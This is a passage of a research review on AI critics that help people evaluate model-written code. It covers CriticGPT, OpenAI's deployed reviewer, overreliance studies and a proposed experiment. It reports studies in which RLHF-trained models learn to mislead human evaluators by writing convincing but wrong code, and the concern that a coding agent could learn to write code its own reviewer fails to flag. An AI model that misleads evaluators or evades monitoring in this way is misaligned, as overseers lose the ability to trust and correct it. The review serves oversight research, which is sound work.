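On the planted bugs, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On ChatGPT's own mistakes, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time. They preferred critiques by a contractor working with CriticGPT to those by a contractor alone 60.4% of the time. The published intervals around these two figures are narrow because they use a 69% confidence level. At the usual 95% level, they would run from about 58% to 67% and from about 56% to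 65%, still above 50% in both cases.

Contractors who worked with CriticGPT started with its comments already filled in. They often kept comments unchanged and often deleted them, but less often edited them or added their own. On ChatGPT's own mistakes, the results were:

| Who wrote the critique | Coverage of serious problems | Trivial or invented problems |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Lowest | Fewest |
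| CriticGPT alone | Much higher | Most |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

At the same coverage, the human-AI pair reported fewer invented problems than any of the models alone. The contractors therefore helped mainly by removing bad comments. They added little coverage, much like the reviewers in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, who found few defects beyond those in the AI review they started from.

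The paper also includes CriticGPT's comments on the `/safedir` task from the Stanford experiment. GPT-4 had written a function that converted the requested path to an absolute one and checked whether it started with "/safedir". CriticGPT correctly warned that an attacker could get around this with a symbolic link or a similarly named directory, such as `/safedir2`. It suggested comparing the paths with Python's `commonpath` function "or a more robust method". The `commonpath` comparison would stop the second attack, but the code of a programmer who relied on it would still be vulnerable to the first, because the comparison doesn't resolve symbolic links.

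CriticGPT also flagged the function's read-only file access as a possible source of vulnerabilities. Read-only access is usually the safer choice, and McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the critique exaggerated some of the problems in this example. A rater who believed every comment would have marked the program down for its read-only access as well as for its real flaw.

### Better critiques or better verdicts?

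The preference results measure the quality of critiques. They don't show whether a critic helps people tell correct programs from faulty ones, because every program in the two main tests contained a known bug. A critic could help people catch more faulty programs but also, by inventing bugs, lead them to reject more correct ones, much like the general wariness in the earlier example.

In an appendix, McAleese and colleagues describe a separate experiment that measured verdicts. They collected difficult problems from programming competitions and, for each one, a ChatGPT solution that passed the tests and another that failed. Contractors saw one critique of each solution and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. The critiques did not significantly help, and the researchers call the results "broadly negative".

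OpenAI's researchers suspect that the problems were too hard for the critics. To get any correct solutions, they had to generate many attempts, and the failed attempts contained bugs that the critics could not find. The experiment also used an early critic, without the search for better critiques. It shows, unsurprisingly, that a weak critic helps little on hard problems, and a better critic might have helped more.

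Neither experiment directly measured how often people accepted wrong critiques. The pairs passed on fewer invented problems than CriticGPT alone, so contractors must have removed some, but the paper doesn't report what share they kept. It also doesn't report how often a false criticism of the correct competition program led someone to pick the incorrect one.

In another, more relevant test, OpenAI ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got similarly low ratings.

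CriticGPT probably found real errors that the first contractor missed. But the 24% covers only answers that the critic flagged, while the 6% comes from a separate sample, so they are not directly comparable. Some people may also have lowered their ratings because a false critique convinced them, and nobody independently checked which critiques were right.

OpenAI did not test whether critique-assisted ratings produce a better coding model. McAleese and colleagues say that test would have been ideal but was too expensive. They warn that AI critics could add their own consistent biases to the ratings, which could make the trained model worse.

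### When training rewards code that looks right

Training can also make a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with people who had no AI critic. They taught DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small model, to imitate correct solutions to programming problems, then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

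Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of code to train a reward model, so they used a stand-in for human approval. In a pilot study, people usually judged a program by writing two or three simple tests. The researchers therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This reward correlated with people's later judgements (0.59) almost as well as those judgements correlated with one another (0.63).

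Ten students experienced in Python then judged programs the model had written before and after this training. They had ten minutes for each program, could write and run their own tests, and did not know which version of the model had written it.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs that people approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| All judgements that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
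| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

The first row is the false-positive rate, which corresponds to the overreliance rate in the earlier four-outcome table if the students could have found the errors. It covers only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in how many problems the model solved can't explain the increase. Overall approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share of correct programs barely changed.

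The students spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't putting in less effort. But those programs were harder to read, with more complicated control flow and fewer *helper functions*, small named functions that each do one part of the job. Students who couldn't follow the logic had to depend on their tests. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five tests a student wrote, while wrong programs from before the training typically failed the first. The trained model also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

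In one example, a tangled program passed all of the students' tests but only 27% of the full set of tests for the problem. The earlier version of the model had written a tidier program that passed 58% of the full set, but the students could easily find its error.

The design partly explains this result, because people who judge programs with simple tests will naturally approve more of them if training rewards passing simple tests. But the same thing happened when Wen and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about long texts, using two reward models that had learned from real human judgements. People's approval of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the trained models misled people far less often.

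Only ten people judged the programs, and the rise in their error rates was barely significant (p = 0.049). The model was small and is now old, so these percentages can't be applied to current coding models. The experiment still gives a reason to test critics on programs that training has made convincing, because the bugs that contractors planted in OpenAI's study had not been selected by training in this way. Wen and colleagues note that most research on AI assistance for human evaluators has left out such misleading errors.

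### OpenAI's deployed reviewer

OpenAI later built a code reviewer for everyday use, described in a post on its alignment blog, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). The reviewer is part of the coding models GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It can search the whole project and run its code, whereas CriticGPT was given only a short program. OpenAI uses it on all its own pull requests, and by October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day.

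The team deliberately gave up some recall for greater precision, because developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. In their account, a comment is worth making if it has a positive expected value:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking it takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment that is 80% likely to be right saves 48 − 10 − 4 = 34 minutes on average. For one that is 20% likely, the average is 12 − 10 − 16 = −14 minutes, so the reviewer should leave it out. But if the possible bug could waste 10 hours, even the second comment would be worth making.

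For training, OpenAI uses a different set of automated checks that catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise more false alarms. These checks can also use extra information about the task instead of inferring what a developer intended. Trębacz and colleagues argue that a single system would do both jobs badly. The deployed reviewer helps people decide what to merge, so its results are not a test of critique-assisted ratings for training.

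The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that OpenAI's coding agent wrote entirely by itself. Authors changed their code after 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. The post doesn't report how many of the changes were improvements. More than 80% of reactions to the comments were positive, but developers can also react positively to a convincing false alarm.

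Comments can be very hard to check. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said that even the experienced engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate the comments struggled to judge those on code they did not maintain. Several times, Trębacz thought a comment on her own code was wrong and learned only after an hour of investigating that it was right. Raters with ten or twenty minutes per program could easily reject a comment like that, or accept a false one that sounded plausible.

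Trębacz also said that people at OpenAI were starting to rely on the reviewer and might assume that code it approved was safe to deploy. OpenAI monitors how many issues still get through, and she said this was not yet a prominent problem. The blog post calls overreliance "a serious risk", though it reports that fewer merged pull requests now need bug fixes later. It gives no figures for this decline and describes no comparison group.

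The reviewer and the coding agent are the same model, so the agent could learn to write code that the reviewer doesn't flag. OpenAI monitors this by comparing how often the reviewer finds problems in AI-written and human-written code, and concludes that it remains similarly effective on both. But when the researchers limited how much work the reviewer could do, its ability to find known bugs fell more on AI-written code than on human-written code. That could mean that the model has trouble detecting its own mistakes, or that the bugs left in its code were harder to find.

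### Human experiments since CriticGPT

The closest recent experiment on human judgments tested explanations instead of critiques. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and two colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals, to judge assertions written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each participant saw ten short functions, which they could assume were correct, and decided whether the assertion beside each one described it accurately. Most assertions came with an AI-written explanation of varying quality.

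Participants recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, and more experienced programmers did no better.

One function returned the elements that two lists had in common, without duplicates. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it correctly returned [1], but the faulty assertion expected [1, 1], which kept the duplicate from the first list. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion recognized that it was wrong.

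The explanations did not improve accuracy overall, even when they were correct. People were less accurate with explanations that left out part of what the assertion checked than with complete ones (p = 0.037). They also felt more confident with the incomplete explanations than with none (4.25 vs. 3.99, p = 0.005). The researchers did not correct these results for multiple comparisons, and the effect on accuracy in particular may not remain significant if they did.

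A correct critique might have helped where the explanations did not, because it would have identified what was wrong with an assertion instead of describing what the assertion does. For example, a critic that pointed out the missing duplicates would have given participants a specific claim to check. The experiment can't show how they would have reacted to a false claim.

*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), an online experiment with 34 participants, found that more detailed explanations increased software engineers' trust in AI reviewers. The researchers did not test whether explanations helped people detect wrong recommendations, so the results cannot show whether the extra trust was justified. They say testing this would take a larger experiment with both correct and flawed recommendations.

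A New York University team tried a harder version of the problem, described in *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*. People who could not program had to decide which of two outputs a function would produce, with help from models that argued for the right or wrong answer. This setup was meant to imitate a future in which AI systems understand things that human experts don't. The team ran two pilots and then dropped the project, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus could not argue well enough for wrong answers to easy questions.

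Other researchers have replaced the human judge with a weaker model. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one model solves a programming problem, another agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a third judges the solution after the first two discuss it. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that the critic's opening message helped the judge as much as a full debate did, which is encouraging for single critiques. With some pairs of models, though, debate did not help on code, because the judge summarized the arguments without verifying them. These experiments are much cheaper than experiments with people, but they can't show whether people would make the same mistake.

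Experiments outside programming have measured more directly how people perform when the AI is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about, with a short explanation of each. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the AI's suggestions were correct, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when they were wrong. The assistance therefore helped mainly by getting people to adopt correct answers, and did little to help them catch the AI's mistakes.

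The form of the help may matter too. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims with an AI assistant. Those shown only evidence or a debate, which steered them less strongly toward one answer, did no worse than people without help on the claims the AI had misjudged. In *Confirmation bias*, by contrast, people who did their own online research became more confident in an AI's answers even when those answers were wrong. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues found that teams checking whether published research could be reproduced gained no measurable advantage from AI assistance and detected fewer major errors with it.

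## Do the programming findings carry over to critique-assisted evaluation?

The programming findings carry over in part. People who judge model-written code with an AI critic will probably check the criticisms it makes, but may search too little for faults it doesn't mention. The evidence for this comes mostly from experiments on code review. The better-known experiments on writing code are weaker evidence because their participants had a different task.

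### The argument, premise by premise

The case for expecting overreliance among evaluators, the people who rate a model's code to train or test it, goes like this:

1. Programmers check AI-written code less than they should.
2. Evaluators find checking about as costly as programmers do.
3. A critic's comments affect evaluators in the way an assistant's suggestions affect programmers.
4. So evaluators will accept wrong critiques they could have seen through, and will miss faults the critiques omit.

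The first premise is true only in a weak form. Most of the security experiments, including the largest, by Jost and colleagues, found no significant harm from ordinary AI assistants, so the premise can't rest on the claim that AI makes people's code less secure. The silent-defect experiment, where most of the defects stayed in the code, supports it better.

The second premise holds for some kinds of checking. Like programmers, some of OpenAI's contractors had to judge code that used unfamiliar libraries. McAleese and colleagues let the contractors decline tasks, but the contractors declined only 4%, usually because the task was broken or not in English, so they rarely turned down code for being too hard.

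A critique makes this work easier only for the bugs it mentions. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) points out that verifying a bug is easier than finding one. If a critic says that the earlier shipping function charges for an order of exactly 50, the evaluator can check by running one line of code. If the critic doesn't mention the bug, the evaluator still has to search the whole program.

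The third premise is the most doubtful. Accepting a suggestion completes part of a programmer's job, but a criticism gives an evaluator one more thing to check. When the critic reports no problems, the effect is more like that of a suggestion, because the evaluator can approve the program and move on.

The results fit this distinction fairly well. Tufano and colleagues found that reviewers kept most of GPT-4's comments but identified no more of the injected defects than people working alone. In *Self-critiquing models*, which used questions about text passages, people with AI help reported more flaws than people without it, but most of those flaws came from the model. They took about as many flaws from the model as unaided people found, so they must have contributed fewer of their own than unaided people did. That could mean they searched less, or that the model had already listed what they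 would have found.

Evaluators can also believe a wrong verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, researchers at Google DeepMind had people fact-check sentences written by Gemini and showed them different parts of an AI assistant's work. The key comparison covered 280 sentences on which the assistant was unsure. Raters who saw both its reasoning and its verdicts did worse than unaided raters on the sentences it had misjudged (p < 0.001), even though the interface warned them several times that the information could be misleading.

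Raters who saw only search results and quoted evidence were more accurate than unaided raters, both where the assistant was right (79.3% compared with 71.3%) and where it was wrong (64.0% compared with 61.5%). A typical critique looks more like the display that did harm, since it gives a verdict and argues for it.

### How the two jobs differ

The table compares a programmer who uses an AI assistant with an evaluator who uses an AI critic. The last column gives the effect each difference should have on the evaluator's overreliance.

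| | Programmer with an assistant | Evaluator with a critic | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Author | Judge | Lowers it a little |
| Goal | Finish a working program | Find errors and give a verdict | Lowers it |
| AI's output | Code to use | Criticism of code | Lowers it for false claims, not for omissions |
| Ownership | Often has to maintain the code | Rarely sees the code again | Raises it |
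| Expertise | Often knows the project | May not know the library or the purpose | Raises it |
| Time | Often flexible | Often a fixed amount per program | Raises it if time is short |
| Feedback | Tests, colleagues and users expose some errors | Often none | Raises it |
| Code optimized to win approval | To some extent | Often, and for approval by people like the evaluator | Raises it |

The roles of programmer and evaluator are becoming more alike. *From Preventive to Reactive* found that engineers who use AI tend to leave security until review instead of considering it while writing code. Someone who hands a whole task to a coding agent and then inspects the result is already doing much of an evaluator's job.

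A reviewer's goal seems to matter a great deal. In *Less is More*, Braz and Aeberhard (2022) had 150 people review code and asked some of them to focus on security. They report that this made people eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even when it was tailored to the vulnerabilities in that change. Evaluators told to look for errors should therefore miss fewer than programmers trying to finish something. But the instruction has to name the right kind of error, and a critic's list of minor complaints could draw attention to the wrong kind.

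There is little direct evidence on ownership. Reviewers at Meta felt responsible for checking AI-written fixes. Evaluators who never hear about the code again may not, although their employer can pay them for accuracy. Wen and colleagues offered $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one, and people still approved almost half of the wrong programs from the trained model.

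The evidence on expertise is mixed. More experienced programmers wrote somewhat more secure code in the Gemini experiment, but they were no better at judging AI-written assertions. Nobody has tested the effect of time pressure by giving evaluators the same programs and critiques with different deadlines.

Practice may not protect evaluators either. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, raters' unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in a later one. In that later round, showing raters the assistant's reasoning, verdicts and confidence significantly lowered their accuracy on the sentences the assistant was unsure about (p = 0.004). As the raters improved, they made fewer mistakes that the assistant could correct, and following its advice put more of their correct answers at risk.

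The last row of the table has the best evidence. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people approved more of a model's wrong programs after the model was trained on human approval. Programmers also use models trained this way, so they face some of the same problem.

### Which experiments count most

The CriticGPT study is the closest to critique-assisted evaluation because experienced contractors judged model-written code with an AI critic, but it didn't measure how often they believed a false comment. The GPT-4 review experiment is the next closest. Its participants reviewed code with known defects and real AI comments, but people had written most of the code and nobody had to approve or reject it.

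The fact-checking experiments test the kind of judgement that critique-assisted evaluation requires, but they don't use code. Review experiments without AI, such as the one by Braz and Aeberhard, do use code, but participants have no AI critique to judge. The code-writing experiments are the least relevant, because insecure code can result from a bad prompt or a botched edit, neither of which shows how someone would treat a critique.

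In the two studies closest to critique-assisted evaluation, people added little to what the AI had found. Neither study shows how much of this was due to overreliance, because the remaining faults may have been hard to find.

### A thousand programs

This matters even when the critic helps, as a hypothetical example shows. A model writes 1,000 programs, 300 of which have a bug. An evaluator working alone catches half of the buggy programs and approves the other 150. The critic catches 60% of the 300 buggy programs and misses 120. For now, we assume that nobody rejects a correct program.

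If the evaluator simply follows the critic, 120 buggy programs get through. If both check independently and the evaluator rejects every program in which either finds a bug, the number is:

300 × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.6) = 60

| | Buggy programs approved | Correct verdicts | Buggy share of approved programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator alone | 150 | 85% | 17.6% |
| Evaluator defers to the critic | 120 | 88% | 14.6% |
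| Both check independently | 60 | 94% | 7.9% |

A study that compared only the first two rows would report that the critic improved accuracy, and it would be right. But independent checking would have stopped 90 more buggy programs than the evaluator alone, and deference stops only 30 more. The share of the possible gain that is lost is:

(120 − 60) / (150 − 60) = 2/3

Most evaluators will fall somewhere between full deference and full effort. If the evaluator finds a share *s* of the 120 bugs that the critic missed, the loss is:

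[120(1 − *s*) − 60] / 90

An evaluator who finds 15 of the 120 bugs (*s* = 1/8) loses half of the possible gain. In the GPT-4 review experiment, people added roughly 14% of the injected defects that the AI had missed. An evaluator who found the same share here would lose a little under half of the possible gain.

The figure of 60 also assumes that the bugs the critic misses are no harder for the evaluator than the rest. If they are harder, there is less to lose by deferring:

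| Share of the critic's missed bugs the evaluator would find alone | Buggy programs approved if both check fully | Possible gain | Share of gain lost by deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 90 | 67% |
| 25% | 90 | 60 | 50% |
| 10% | 108 | 42 | 29% |

In every row, the evaluator still catches 150 bugs without the critic. Deferring to the critic therefore wastes at least half of the possible gain only if the evaluator could have found at least a quarter of the bugs the critic missed.

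False objections can cancel the benefit. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) tested AI reviewers on small programs and corrected the benchmarks' faulty labels. The reviewers rejected 3.7% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 5.9% when they also had to explain and fix any problem. At the 5.9% rate, an evaluator who always deferred to the AI would reject 41 of the 700 correct programs, and overall accuracy would be 83.9%, slightly below the evaluator's 85% alone. Deferring would reduce accuracy if the AI rejected more than 30 correct programs, or 4.3%. That threshold would be higher if the evaluator also rejected some correct programs when working alone.

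### Why it matters which bugs get through

If the aim is only to measure how good a model is, 120 wrong approvals distort the result by the same amount whatever the bugs are. In training, the kind of bug also matters, because the model changes in response to the ratings.

First, imagine that the critic's 120 misses are scattered, so that every buggy program has a 40% chance of getting through, whatever its bug. A correct program always earns approval and a buggy one earns it 40% of the time, so correct code still does better on average. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automated rewards, gives the factor by which such mistakes weaken the training signal:

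*J* = 1 − false-approval rate − false-rejection rate

Here *J* is 1 − 0.4 − 0 = 0.6. The signal is weaker, but it still points toward correct code.

If all 120 misses involved an omitted permission check and the critic caught every other bug, the overall false-approval rate would still be 40%. *J* would be 1 for the other bugs, so training would work perfectly on them, but it would be 0 for permission checks, because the evaluator would approve a program with or without one. Training might even favor omitting the check if that also made the code shorter or easier for the evaluator to follow.

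The error rate measured before training also becomes misleading. Once the model stops making the other 180 bugs, the critic misses every buggy program that remains. The false-approval rate rises from 40% to 100%, although the critic hasn't changed.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* when they trained small models on arithmetic with deliberately faulty rewards. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly affected the final result. When the reward also accepted close but wrong answers, the false-approval rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps and learning stalled. In another run, the reward accepted any wrong answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. The initial error rate did not predict whether learning would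 slow, stall or collapse.

Consistent errors don't always do this much damage. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small coding models with either a benchmark's original tests, about three per task, or a set of about 100 extra ones. The same wrong programs passed the original tests every time, and in the main model about half of the wrongly rewarded programs had real bugs. Yet after 400 training steps, the model trained on the weaker tests was only 0.2 percentage points worse on new tasks, and the experiment ruled out a loss of more than about 0.75 points. The models did not exploit the gaps in the tests more as training went on. Larger models and longer training might give a different result.

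Raters who defer to an AI critic are more likely to make the same errors as each other. Unaided raters miss different things, which is why a majority vote among them raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6% in *Human-AI Complementarity*. If all the raters follow the same critic, they all miss what it misses, and a vote can't correct that.

Adding a second critic may not help much. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared 15 models and reports that pairing different model families lowered the correlation but did not remove the shared blind spot.

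### An experiment to settle it

The question needs an experiment in which evaluators give a final verdict on programs whose bugs the researchers already know. It should use current models for both the code and the critiques, and recruit people who do this work for a living. The researchers would randomly assign evaluators to four groups:

- The first group judges the programs without a critique.
- The second sees the critique from the start.
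- The third records its findings and a provisional verdict, then sees the critique and gives a final verdict.
- The fourth sees a critique and a second model's defense of the program.

The fourth group is worth including because debate improved people's judgments on unfamiliar scientific topics in one experiment. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer did not improve it. The fact-checking raters in *Human-AI Complementarity* got no benefit from a debate, so debate may not help with code.

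Researchers would also need to control what the critiques contain. Each program would have several versions of its critique, and each evaluator would see only one of them:

| Program | Critique | Wrong verdict | What the wrong verdict may indicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy | Names the bug | Approve | Underreliance |
| Buggy | Raises only minor points elsewhere | Approve | Overreliance on an incomplete critique |
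| Buggy | Reports no problems | Approve | Overreliance on silence |
| Correct | Makes a false objection | Reject | Overreliance on a wrong critique |
| Correct | Reports no problems | Reject | Underreliance |

The main comparison uses the same buggy program twice, once with no critique and once with a critique that omits the bug. If 50% of unaided evaluators catch the bug but only 35% of those with the incomplete critique do, the critique has lowered the detection rate by 15 percentage points. Unlike in the GPT-4 review experiment, the bug's difficulty can't explain the gap, because the bug is the same in both conditions.

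Researchers would have to plant false objections, because current critics make few of them on small programs. In Farrag's study, model judges found that 99.5% of the explanations for correctly rejected programs identified the planted defect. False alarms that critics actually raised would be more convincing than invented ones. Shen and colleagues collected 27, most of which objected to behavior that the project's official fix also has.

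Their 90 patches could also supply some of the programs, but only 23 of the 55 wrong ones remain after excluding those where the bug report may not require what the stricter test checks. The patches are for old public bugs, and Claude Opus 5.5 was more likely to accept a wrong patch when it could recall the official fix. The 1,000 public changes in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* are a larger source. The researchers checked a sample of 40 bugs from their collection process and found that 37 were real and detectable. The experiment should also include recent code that the models can't have seen, and programs written by a model trained to win approval.

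The main outcome should be the final verdict, reported separately for buggy and correct programs. The number of comments people keep can't replace it, since someone can keep every comment and still judge the program correctly. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of bugs caught would take roughly 390 independent verdicts on buggy programs in each group, compared with the 24 reviews per condition that Tufano and colleagues had. The study would need even more verdicts because each person would judge several programs, so their verdicts wouldn't be fully independent.

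If evaluators catch as many bugs with an incomplete critique as with none, the third premise is wrong about omissions, and showing the critique first does little harm. If they catch clearly fewer, the concern from programming also applies to critique-assisted evaluation, and the third group's results would show whether recording a verdict before seeing the critique prevents the drop.

A second stage could test the effect on training. McAleese and colleagues considered it too expensive to train separate models on ratings made with different critiques, but Zhang's experiment suggests a cheaper version. Researchers could train two copies of a small model, changing only which group's verdicts supply the reward, then count the bugs of each kind that each copy writes.
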